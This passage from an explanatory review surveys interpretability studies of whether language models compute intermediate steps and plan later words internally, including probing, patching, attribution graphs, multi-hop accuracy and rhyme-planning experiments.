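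Parity is an extreme case because partial progress gives no hint of the answer. Qwen3-32B also can't do the task without written steps. When it had to answer immediately, it was right 46.8% of the time, no better than guessing. If the model can't work out an answer in a single forward pass, its hidden states are unlikely to contain one early in the trace. The result is good evidence that the model relies on the written count, as the theory of limited depth predicts. But the model could still have a plan from the start, such as going through the digits in order, counting the 7s and checking whether the total is odd.

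On knowledge questions, the probe could sometimes decode the answer within the first few tokens. Xu and colleagues used this to decide when a model could skip its reasoning. With a strict threshold, Qwen3-32B skipped 16.2% of its traces on CommonsenseQA, 12.4% on MMLU and none on the mathematics tasks, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.03 points.

On almost every task, however, the early signal was less accurate than the answer the model gave when it had to respond without reasoning. Xu and colleagues therefore regard the signal as a rough impression of the answer rather than the result of a hidden calculation. The accuracy gap may also mean that a model about to reason doesn't first work out its best immediate answer.

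Sun and colleagues found a similar delay when predicting whether Llama would get a GSM8K problem right. A probe on the first few steps averaged an AUROC of only about 0.63, while features from the last step and the move to the final answer averaged 0.83 and peaked at 0.87. Hidden states early in a solution therefore contain little information about how it will turn out, even about whether the answer will be correct.

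### Lengths, upcoming words and coarse plans

The other two Tele-Lens targets also gave little sign of a detailed plan. On most tasks, the probes were poor at predicting a trace's total length from its first tokens. Parity and Subsum were exceptions in the task-trained model, but their traces simply get longer as the list in the prompt does. The predictions were much less accurate on Cycle, where the length depends on the path the model has to find.

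Xu and colleagues tested whether probes could predict upcoming tokens, counting a prediction as correct if the true token was among the probe's five most likely choices. In the task-trained model, accuracy was above 50% for the next two tokens and then generally declined. It stayed higher for longer on tasks such as Parity, where the trace follows a regular pattern. Probe accuracy was much lower for Qwen3-32B on all the tasks.

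Eight tokens is about half a sentence. Intervention studies have found models choosing a rhyme before writing the line, and a probe with this range may be able to detect that, but the next subgoal in most solutions is further away. Predicting exact words is also a strict test, because a model that had already selected the classroom desks as its next subgoal could begin "Classroom desks:", "First, the classrooms" or "There are 3 rooms", and the probe would have to predict which.

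Length is an equally indirect measure of a plan. Someone can decide to solve a problem in three parts without being able to predict how many words each part will take or how often they will need to correct a mistake. Tele-Lens provides good evidence that the model lacks precise early knowledge of the answer on tasks like Parity, and of the trace's wording or length on most tasks. It doesn't show whether the model has a short list of subgoals, because Xu and colleagues didn't train a probe to detect one.

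Xu and colleagues cite earlier work that was more favourable to the idea that models plan, including a study in which early hidden states predicted the number of reasoning steps and other features of the response. They argue that such studies covered fewer kinds of task than theirs. Their results on Parity and Subsum show how a probe can predict length well by picking up a simple feature of the prompt.

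### Why a short horizon and a full plan can coexist

The same network could produce both the Tele-Lens results and those of Ye and colleagues, although the two seem to contradict each other. Before writing the first step, Ye and colleagues' small networks could identify nearly all the quantities a solution would need.

The main difference is what the probes had to predict. Ye and colleagues' probes predicted whether the answer depends on a given quantity. On the desk problem, they would predict that the total depends on the classrooms and the library but not on the bicycles, whereas Tele-Lens would try to predict the total itself, 40. A model can work out which quantities matter without doing any arithmetic. Ye and colleagues also probed for numerical values, but only for quantities that the solution had already computed, so their results don't suggest that the network had the final answer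 in advance.

The probes also gave the networks different amounts of help. Ye and colleagues' method let the network process the name of a quantity before the probe read its hidden state. Tele-Lens reads a hidden state that the model produced while writing its own trace, with no added input. If a model can work out the role of the library desks when it reads their name, but doesn't keep that information available at every token, Ye and colleagues' method will find it but Tele-Lens may miss it.

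Training matters too. The small networks learned to imitate solutions with no unnecessary steps, so they had to choose a useful quantity at the first step. A general reasoning model can correct a wrong start later, so it has less need to settle everything at the beginning. The task-trained model in Xu and colleagues' study removes part of this difference because it was trained on all 12 tasks, but its reward depended on the answer and the format, so leaving out unnecessary steps did not increase its reward.

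Zhong and colleagues' results suggest that network size is not the main reason for the disagreement. Using a method much like Ye and colleagues', they added a statement, probed for its place in the proof, and found readable structure in Qwen3-14B before the model had written anything. Qwen3-32B, in which Tele-Lens found such a short horizon, belongs to the same family. Researchers could test both findings on Qwen3-32B by adding the name of each quantity to a GSM8K problem and probing for whether the answer depends on that quantity. The bicycles would be a good first test, since a model with even a coarse plan should already have ruled them out.

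## Interventions on layers: are sub-results computed in sequence?

When a model answers the desk problem with just "40", it may have calculated 24 and 16 in its middle layers and added them in later ones, or it may have reached 40 in a less orderly way. Probes alone can't show which happened, so researchers change the computation at a particular layer and see how the answer changes.

### Hiding the examples partway up

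Yang and colleagues built 15 two-step tasks, such as turning "fast" into "Slow". They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each prompt gives five example pairs, such as "good" and "Bad", and then a new word. The model has to infer the task from the pairs.

In their first experiment, the researchers chose a layer and blocked all attention to the example pairs from that layer upwards. A block that starts at the bottom layer prevents the model from inferring the task, while one that starts near the top makes no difference. When the block started in between, the models often gave a half-finished answer, such as "slow". As the researchers moved the starting layer up, these answers became more common and then gave way to complete ones, so the two curves cross in an X shape on a graph.

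The result suggests that the models learn the antonym rule from the examples in earlier layers and the capitalisation rule in later ones. They may not apply the rules in the same order.

The order may also depend on the kind of rule. In a test with more realistic instructions, Yang and colleagues hid a prompt's constraints from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in the same way. Compliance with formatting constraints rose sharply when the constraints stayed visible up to layers 17 to 20, while compliance with constraints on tone and content rose more gradually. Capitalisation is also formatting, so "slow" may come before "Slow" because models handle formatting late, whatever else the task involves.

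### Moving a step into another prompt

The second experiment tests whether each step has its own reusable representation. The researchers averaged the hidden state at the last token over 100 prompts for a two-step task. They then patched this average into prompts that called for only one of the steps and gave no examples. If the model now performs that step, the average must have carried the instruction for it. They score the effect as

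strength = (patched accuracy − accuracy without examples) / (accuracy with examples − accuracy without examples)

using whichever layer gives the best patched accuracy. If a model scores 10% without examples, 90% with them and 74% after patching, the strength is 64/80, or 0.8. These are the scores for six tasks in Llama-3.1-8B:

| Task | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym, then capitalise | 0.92 | 0.24 |
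| Country's capital, then lower case | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Antonym, then translate into Spanish | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Last country in a list, then its capital | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| Adjective in a list, then its antonym | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| Last item in a list, then its first letter | 0.29 | 1.01 |

The mean is 0.66, which Yang and colleagues take as evidence of separate representations for the steps. Over all 15 tasks it is 0.60.

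The scores vary mostly with the type of step rather than its position. Finding an antonym scores 0.92 when it comes first and 0.94 when it comes second, and naming a country's capital scores 0.88 and 0.98. Across the 15 tasks, steps that recall a fact or a related word score at least 0.88 in this model, while steps that pick an item from a list score at most 0.44.

Capitalisation seems to break the pattern, scoring 0.24 when the first step is finding an antonym but 0.99 when it is choosing the last item in a list. This may be because the test prompts for capitalisation contain only one word, so choosing the last item just returns that word. A hidden state that represented the whole two-step task would therefore also give the right answer. The same is true of all six tasks that begin by picking an item, and the second step has the high score in all six, so these scores don't require a separate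 representation of the second step.

In the other nine tasks, the first step transfers well but the second scores between 0.01 and 0.49, so the experiment never clearly recovers both steps from the same task in this model. The scores also don't show the order of the steps, because each score comes from the best layer for that step. The claim of sequential scheduling therefore depends on the masking experiment and on what the researchers could read from the layers in between.

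### Reading the layers in between

The logit lens converts an earlier layer's hidden state into token probabilities as if that state came from the top layer. Yang and colleagues used it to track how highly each layer ranked the intermediate and final answers. When Llama-3.1-8B had to turn "France" into "paris", the intermediate answer "Paris" ranked highest in the middle layers, and "paris" overtook it a few layers later.

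Staged computation would produce this pattern, but "Paris" and "paris" differ only in case. A middle layer might represent the city without settling how to write it, and the lens would then show the usual spelling. Like a probe, the logit lens can't show whether later layers use what it finds. A stricter test would replace "slow" with "small" in the middle layers and check whether the model answers "Small".

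### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have associated Dallas directly with Austin.

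To find out, they drew an attribution graph, a map of which internal components influenced the answer on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how to build one:

1. Train a second network to reproduce the outputs of the model's feedforward networks. Its units, called features, are mostly inactive on any given token, and many correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.
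2. Substitute the features for the feedforward networks. For the prompt in question, add a correction for whatever the features miss and freeze the attention weights at their original values, so that the output matches the model's exactly.
3. Calculate the direct effect of each active feature on each later one. This is a × w, where a is the first feature's activation and w is the strength of the connection.
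4. Remove the features that have little influence on the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of them and about 80% of the explained effect.
5. Group similar features by hand and label the groups.

Freezing the attention weights makes the effects additive. If a Texas feature has an activation of 2 and a connection of 0.3 to a feature that promotes "Austin", it adds 0.6 to that feature's input, on top of the other contributions. But because the weights are frozen, the graph doesn't explain why the model attended to particular tokens.

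In the Dallas graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital city. The Texas features and the capital-naming features together promote "Austin". The graph also contains a direct connection from Dallas to "Austin", which Lindsey and colleagues describe as a shortcut alongside the two-step path through Texas.

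The graph describes the substitute network, so the researchers tested the graph's predictions on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model gave the capitals of other states. When they instead suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Substituting features for some places that are not US states also worked, but those features had to be activated more strongly.

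The swap is good evidence that the second step uses the result of the first, because the model gave the right capital for a state that the prompt didn't imply. It doesn't show how much the two-step path normally contributes. The researchers chose the strength of the intervention, and a strong enough one could override a shortcut that usually contributes much to the answer. The example was also selected, and Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try.

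### Swapping unwritten steps on many prompts

A later study of Claude models, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reports how often such swaps work. It uses a refinement of the logit lens that corrects for how representations change between layers. At each layer, the researchers measured how a small change to the hidden state h affects the final layer, averaged over 1,000 ordinary texts. This average is a matrix J, and the lens converts Jh, rather than h, into token probabilities.

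In one example, the model must give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step factual prompts with randomly chosen replacements, the swap produced the answer that matched the replacement 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

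Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer, as it should if the model finds the animal before the number of legs. This is evidence against another explanation for why the intermediate swap works. If the direction for "spider" partly overlaps with the one for "8", exchanging "spider" for "ant" might directly insert some of the answer "6", but then both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

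In a longer calculation from the same study, Opus 4.5 was given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" and answered 49 without writing any steps. The intermediate results are 21 and 42. All three numbers began to rise in the lens's ranking together, but they reached the top in the order of the calculation. With the layers rescaled from 0 to 100, 21 reached the top at around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. In patching experiments, the same depths mattered for the answer.

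This is the clearest case here of a large model carrying out three dependent steps in sequence across its layers. But it covers only one type of problem, a chain in which each result feeds into just one further operation. Also, in 30 to 46% of the factual prompts, swapping the intermediate concept didn't make the expected answer rank first. The swap may have missed part of the representation, or the model may have reached its answer another way.

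### Do harder problems use more layers?

If each step of a problem takes a few layers, a problem with more steps should use later layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for this pattern in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models and didn't find it.

They skipped one layer at a time for the first part of a text and measured how much this changed the model's computations on later tokens. From these effects they calculated a depth score

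d = Σ l eₗ / Σ eₗ

where eₗ is the effect of skipping layer l. If only layers 10 and 30 mattered, and layer 10 mattered three times as much, the score would be (3 × 10 + 1 × 30)/4 = 15. Neither the number of steps in factual questions nor the difficulty of problems from MATH affected the score.

They also erased the information at one token at a time, starting from different layers, to see how late the model still needed it. In the sum (a + b) + c, a model working in sequence could wait to use c until it had added a and b, so it should still need c in later layers. In an arithmetic example on Llama 3.1 8B, every number mattered until about the middle of the network and hardly at all after that. The result for a two-step factual question was less clear, but the second half of the layers again seemed to contribute little to the answer.

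In a third comparison, Csordás and colleagues predicted the hidden states of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The predictions worked best between layers at the same relative depth. The larger model seems to spread similar computations over more layers instead of adding new stages at the end. The researchers conclude that models process everything with a fixed circuit instead of breaking problems down and recombining the results internally.

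Their evidence counts against the idea that each additional step uses another block of layers, but it doesn't rule out stages within a fixed circuit. For every question, a model could look up places in one set of layers and their properties in a later set, which would give one-step and two-step questions the same depth score. The score also measures effects on later tokens, while the crucial computation in the Dallas example may affect only the token the model is about to write. With 20 questions per level, a small shift would also be easy to miss.

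Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, returned to the question with a task whose difficulty is easier to control. Their prompts are short stories about families. In one, Michael has a son, John, who has a sister, Elizabeth. The story ends with "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", and the model has to supply "daughter". The answer is always a single token, so the model has one forward pass to find it. The stories contain 2 to 10 relations, and the models range from the smallest GPT-2 to the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4.

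The logit lens showed that several of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, began to favour the right answer a few layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Smaller models showed little difference, but they were also poor at the task.

The researchers also used patching to trace how information travels. Changing one "brother" to "father" in a chain of siblings changes the correct answer from "brother" to "uncle". The researchers copied single hidden states from the original story into the altered one to find the layer by which information about that word had moved to other tokens. In longer stories, it moved in earlier layers. The models therefore used more layers for longer chains, partly by starting earlier, without finishing later. The order in which they took in the relations varied between models.

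This falls short of showing step-by-step composition. Curth and colleagues tracked information about each relation but didn't look for partial conclusions such as "Jim is Kenneth's grandson". The main patching results also come from stories made up almost entirely of siblings, where an extra link usually leaves the answer unchanged.

The researchers trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories each. When they adjusted all the weights, the pattern became much clearer, and the right answer appeared in later layers for longer stories, especially in larger models. However, these models lost their general language ability and did worse on stories longer than those in training. When the researchers made only small changes to the attention weights, the models kept their language ability and handled longer stories, but the answer appeared at about the same depth for short and long stories.

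Csordás and colleagues also found that small transformers they trained from scratch on mathematics used more layers for later steps, while a Llama model they fine-tuned mostly did not. So the architecture allows a model to use more layers for harder problems, but ordinary pretraining seems to encourage this only slightly. A general model needs many of its layers for other work, such as assembling words from tokens and adjusting the probabilities of the next token.

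### How many steps can a model take without writing?

Accuracy on questions that chain several facts, each called a hop, puts a limit on what the layers can be doing. This accuracy is hard to interpret, though, because models can often guess the answer or may have seen it in training. For example, someone who has never heard of a film's director could still guess that the director speaks English.

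*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, by Greenblatt, reports results on questions designed to limit these shortcuts. A typical question is which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The model has to answer immediately, and guessing the most common answer would succeed less than 5% of the time.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
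| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance. Missing knowledge doesn't explain the failures. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4 without written steps, but it knew 99.7% of the single facts and answered 96.8% of the questions when it could reason in writing. The Gemini figures are a little less certain because the researcher couldn't switch off that model's reasoning. The researcher counted replies that showed any reasoning as wrong, but some of the others may have involved reasoning that the service didn't return.

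The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts with meaningless filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, after the question. Without the filler, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two hops and 18% on three. Filler gives the model more tokens at which to work in parallel, but it can't lengthen the sequence of calculations, because its content is fixed and every token still passes through the same number of layers. The number of layers is therefore not the only limit on these models' scores.

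Another test points to the same conclusion. When the prompt included tables of all the relevant facts and repeated both the tables and the question, Opus 4.5 answered every two- and three-hop question correctly, and more than 75% of four-hop questions. The model therefore has enough layers for four successive lookups in the prompt, but successive lookups in its own memory are harder.

One likely reason is that each layer of an ordinary transformer has its own weights. If a model stores a fact only in its early layers, it can't use that fact for a second hop, because the first hop's result isn't ready until later layers. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a failure that fits this account. Models that knew both facts combined them reliably only when the second hop resembled ones from training. The paper proposes a looped design that runs the same layers repeatedly. Csordás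 and colleagues found that a transformer with shared layers used more of its depth than a standard one.

In training experiments, models are slow to learn to combine facts, even when the facts are in the prompt. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (2026), models with up to 8 billion parameters could retrieve a birth year stated in the prompt almost perfectly. A harder version asked for the birth year of someone described only as born in the same year as another person. After training on a trillion tokens, the 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50% accuracy on this version, and most other models stayed near chance.

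*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but they could combine an invented fact with a real one. That success is strong evidence of two-step reasoning, because the models could not have seen the two facts together before and memorised the answer. Together, the two results also suggest that how a model learned a fact affects whether it can use that fact as a step.

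These hop counts come from models released in 2025 or earlier. Accuracy rose quickly between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro, so newer models may well manage more hops.

### When the answer appears before the steps

Most evidence for staged computation comes from two-hop questions, and longer chains may work differently. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined questions with two to four hops that GPT-J-6B and Llama3-8B had answered correctly. The researchers copied hidden states into a separate prompt that made the model put their contents into words, and recorded the first layer at which each person, place or thing in the chain could be read.

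The table gives averages for Llama3-8B. The first intermediate result comes from the token that names the question's subject, and the answer comes from the last token of the question.

| Hops | First intermediate result readable from layer | Final answer readable from layer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

With two hops, results become readable in the order that sequential computation would produce, but with four, the answer is readable before the first result it supposedly depends on. Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many loosely related facts at once and that later attention layers select among them. On this account, an early trace of the answer resembles a guess, and the effect is stronger in weaker models and on longer chains.

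These questions may be easier to guess than they look. Llama3-8B correctly answered 41% of the four-hop questions for which it could recall every separate fact, whereas Gemini 3 Pro, a far more capable model, was near chance on Greenblatt's four-hop questions. A chain that ends in a country or a language leaves few plausible answers, and the wording alone could make a model more likely to give one of them. Liu and colleagues studied only correct answers, so they probably included many successful guesses. If so, the inversion shows that a model can get a long chain right without following it, but it is weaker evidence of how a model answers when it can't guess.

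### From chains to trees

A chain has one sub-result at each level, but the desk problem has two, 24 and 16, which the model must hold at the same time and then combine. In Greenblatt's tests, models handled this branching much more easily than an added level. Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0% when they had to add two facts, such as an element's atomic number and a person's age at death. When they had to name the element whose atomic number equalled the sum, their scores fell to 7.3% and 36.0%.

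Those questions form a small tree, in which two facts feed an addition and the sum feeds a final lookup. Models can recall the two facts in the same layers, but the lookup needs the sum first. The desk problem needs only two levels of simple arithmetic, so a current model could plausibly solve it as a tree within one forward pass, though this is an inference from accuracy. The swaps described above all change a step in a single chain. The equivalent test for a tree would replace one branch, 24, and check that the other, 16, stays the same while the total changes.

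Written solutions to problems like those on AIME run to hundreds of steps, while these experiments found at most three or four levels inside a single pass. A model that solves such a problem may compute a few steps internally at a time, but it almost certainly needs the text to carry results from one group of steps to the next.

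## Interventions on planned words: does a model hold a later goal?

The text can carry finished results from one step to the next, but a top-down solver also has to keep track of what is still missing. While calculating 3 × 8 = 24 for the classrooms, the solver must remember that the library comes next, or notice it again afterwards. In a flat trace, the library doesn't appear until its own step. A model that writes such a trace could be holding the library goal in its hidden states during the classroom step, or it could be finding the next step by rereading the question.

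Most experiments on this question use single words, not subgoals. A solution to the desk problem can take many forms, so it is hard to specify in advance what a model should have planned. Rhymes and articles are easier to test because a later word is fairly predictable and limits what can come before it. The article before "accountant" has to be "an", and the second line of a couplet has to lead naturally to a word that rhymes with the end of the first. Researchers can change the network's internal representation of the later word and check whether the earlier words change with it.

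### Two conditions for a plan

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define latent planning by what an internal state causes. The state must do both of these things:

- *Forward planning:* it causes the model to write a particular word or concept later on, not just as the next token.
- *Backward planning:* it causes the model to write words beforehand that make the later word fit.

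Reading a future word from a hidden state isn't enough to show that a model is working toward a later goal. A probe could predict the later outputs of a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6, but that model doesn't need a plan. Forward planning isn't enough by itself either. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent Austin when it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would write "is" in between whether or not it knew the capital.

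*Before the Choice* (2026) adds that a hidden state may reveal a possible continuation simply because it encodes how the parts of a problem are related. It also cites evidence that hidden states preserve information the model doesn't use about correct continuations.

### Writing towards "rabbit"

Lindsey and colleagues found the best-known example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using attribution graphs as they had for the Dallas question. They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit".

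When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model tended to write a line ending in "habit". They also made the line end in "green" by suppressing the features for both words and adding one for "green". The same change had no effect at any other token they tried.

The planned word also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features helped produce "like", which sets up the comparison with a starving rabbit, and suppressing these features led the model to use a different construction that suited "habit". This example therefore meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions.

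Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed some plans, or the model may not always make one. In a separate test on 25 randomly chosen poems, they injected a feature for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. After a line about moonlight, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." One of the published lines for "rabbit" ends with "a timid hare", so the injected feature may represent the word's meaning as well as the word itself.

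The first of these figures measures how often the researchers found a goal that the model had set itself, and the second measures how often it wrote towards a goal they had given it. A model could reliably write towards a goal it is given but rarely set its own.

### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". All five usually gave "a" when it was correct. The two smallest never gave "an", the middle two sometimes did, and only the 14-billion-parameter model gave it in more than 80% of the cases that called for it.

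Smaller models sometimes failed even when they could work out what came later. In another task, the prompt described five dogs, four of which left, and the model had to continue from "Now there". Models below 14 billion parameters could work out that one dog remained, but they didn't use that information in time to choose the right verb and wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

To find out how the successful cases worked, Hanna and Ameisen looked for features that represented the upcoming noun just before the article. Setting these features to zero where the model had succeeded made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five where it had failed made "an" much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Boosting random features didn't help. The interventions hardly affected prompts that called for "a", which is the more common article and may need no plan.

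The researchers repeated the intervention while holding all other features fixed, to test whether the "accountant" features raise the probability of "an" directly because the two words often appear together. The effect became much weaker, so the noun features seem to work partly through other features that promote the article. A third task, choosing between the Spanish articles "el" and "la", gave less clear results.

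Even smaller models can choose an article this way. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, studied three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They fitted a linear map from the hidden state just before the article to the final hidden state one token later, from which the model predicts the word after the article. In late layers, that word was among the map's top five predictions about 90% of the time.

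They also found a direction that separates words beginning with a vowel sound from words beginning with a consonant sound. It correctly classified nearly all the words whose first letter is misleading, such as "hour" and "university". When they changed the model's forecast of the word after the article along this direction, the article switched between "a" and "an" in 84 to 90% of cases at the best layers.

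This result doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that small Qwen3 models always choose "a", because the two studies measured different things. Kim and Lee used Wikipedia sentences and kept only the cases where the model had correctly predicted both the article and the next word, so they studied how a model chooses when it succeeds. Hanna and Ameisen also measured how often a model succeeds when it has to infer the noun from a description. Small models can apparently look one word ahead, but not reliably.

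### Does the line lead up to its rhyme?

A couplet requires a longer plan. Hanna and Ameisen had the Qwen3 models complete couplets from 985 opening lines, and the largest produced a rhyme about 60% of the time. They found that the model rhymes mostly by looking back at the first line. Near the end of the second line, it attends to the end of the first, retrieves the sound it has to match, and picks a word.

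To test for planning, the researchers weakened the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and added features for a different one. The larger models then produced the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases, which satisfies the forward condition. The intervention also changed the words leading up to the rhyme, but those changes did not clearly help the model reach the new rhyme. When the researchers removed the last word and had the model choose it again under the same intervention, the model was no more likely to produce the new rhyme after the altered line than after the original one.

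They found some shorter plans. In a few couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". Adding such features while the models wrote children's stories sometimes produced a whole phrase that suited the word, such as "had a recurring dream". Larger models did this more often, but the result depended on how strong the intervention was.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steered each model from one rhyme to another by adding the vector

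s = 1.5 × (μ₂ − μ₁)

to a single token's hidden state near the end of the first line. Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average hidden states for opening lines with the original rhyme and the new one. Steering changed the rhyme in all the models. It could also change the route to the rhyme. After a line ending in "wing", Gemma2 9B wrote that "true joy will sing", but when steered towards words like "night" it wrote "bathed in a golden light".

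Their test of backward planning removes the first line and the last word of the second, then has the model fill in the missing word. For instance, the test checks whether the model writes "trick" when given only "And stood for years, enduring every". If the line was built to lead to its rhyme, the model should often recover the rhyme without seeing the first line. All 23 models did so more often than chance, and they recovered the new rhyme from lines written under steering at similar rates.

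Both studies tested Qwen3 models, so model family alone doesn't explain their disagreement. Maar and colleagues asked whether a line makes its rhyme more likely than chance, and even slight preparation could have that effect. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the model was still being steered and could still attend to the first line, so it could find a rhyme without much help from the words in between.

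A couplet's subject could also explain the results of the easier test. A couplet about a bird's wing is likely to lead to "sing" even if the model never planned the rhyme. The steering results make this explanation less likely, since the same opening lines led to different endings. But the steering vector comes from lines that end in words like "night" and "light", so it may change the subject as well as the sound.

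Maar and colleagues also steered the models at the end of a question towards a noun that needed the other article. This changed both the article and the answer in all 23 models, which is clearer evidence of backward planning, though usually over only one word.

### Storing the rhyme or looking it up

Altering the hidden state at "fright," the end of the first line, can change the rhyme even if the model makes no plan. The model may simply attend to that state when it generates the rhyming word. The line break is a better place to look for a plan because it has no sound to match, and Lindsey and colleagues found one there.

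Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the two locations in 14 Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. Their probes could predict the coming rhyme from the hidden state at the line break, and this signal grew stronger with model size in all three families. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, so the couplet signal reflects something about the task. Tele-Lens found a similarly short horizon.

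They then patched in hidden states from a prompt whose first line ended in a different word, such as "fear" instead of "fright". The table shows how often the second line took on the other prompt's rhyme when they replaced a single token's hidden states in every layer.

| Model | Patching the rhyme word | Patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
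| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information it had stored at the line break. In that model, patching the rhyme word stopped changing the rhyme at around layer 30, just as patching the line break began to change it. The researchers traced this shift to five attention heads, which accounted for about 90% of the effect of patching the line break at the best single layer. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the information at the line break was easy to decode but had almost no influence on the rhyme.

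Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts, but the gap is too large for this to matter much. A bigger limitation is that they measured the final rhyme and not whether the earlier words led up to it. Gemma-3-27B may have stored a sound to match without choosing a word, which would be a looser plan than Claude's choice of "rabbit".

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, looked for the line-break plan in four smaller models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, and didn't find it. Adding a feature for "around" at the line break affected the next word, making Gemma 2 2B begin the next line with "around" in 703 of 720 attempts, but it didn't steer the line towards a new rhyme. One result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which keeps the original rhyme.

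Jacopin also patched Gemma 2 2B's hidden states at the line break with those from a poem that differed only in the word to rhyme with. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines with patching and 4 of 1,260 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An earlier paper, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), had reported that the Claude result replicated in two small models. According to its July 2026 correction, the intervention worked at the last token before the rhyme, where it can directly affect the next word, but not at the line break.

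### Size and model family

Larger models generally do better on these tests, but the minimum size depends on the behaviour. Some models with 1 billion parameters can match an article to the next word. Most models with at least 3 billion parameters change their rhyme when researchers alter the rhyme word's hidden state. Far fewer models store the rhyme at the line break, and size alone doesn't explain which ones do. Maar and colleagues found a strong effect at the line break in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, but Ma and Rui found almost none in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

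A model that can attend to the rhyme word at any time mostly doesn't have to store it elsewhere, so it may still rhyme well without a plan at the line break. Gemma models may store the rhyme because of some detail of their design or training, but the experiments don't identify which one. They also don't show what happens in today's leading models, which are far more capable than the models tested.

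Training may also affect whether a model plans. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that pretraining does little to encourage planning. If a model predicts "a" when the text has "an", training supplies the correct article before the model predicts the noun, much as it supplies the earlier nodes in the path-star task. In reinforcement learning, a model continues from its own words, so a poor early choice can prevent it from getting the reward. Maar and colleagues found stronger signs of planning in instruction-tuned models than in their base versions. This fits the idea that later training helps, although instruction tuning doesn't always include reinforcement learning.

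### Planning and improvising in code

Researchers who study rhymes or articles know in advance which word to look for. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that doesn't require this knowledge. It searches for features that promote a word the model will write later, then suppresses them at an earlier token and lets the model continue. The method counts a feature as planning if suppressing it changes the next token and at least one word between that token and the later word, and removes the later word from the output. If the feature matters only just before the later word, the method counts this as improvising.

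They applied the method to Gemma-2-2B on 60 short programming tasks that its instruction-tuned version could solve. The model planned in 13 tasks and improvised in 11, and the other 36 received neither label. Cases were ambiguous if, for example, the later word already appeared in the prompt or the intervention reduced the output to nonsense. The model also improvised on the carrot couplet, ending it with "a crunchy habit". The features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word.

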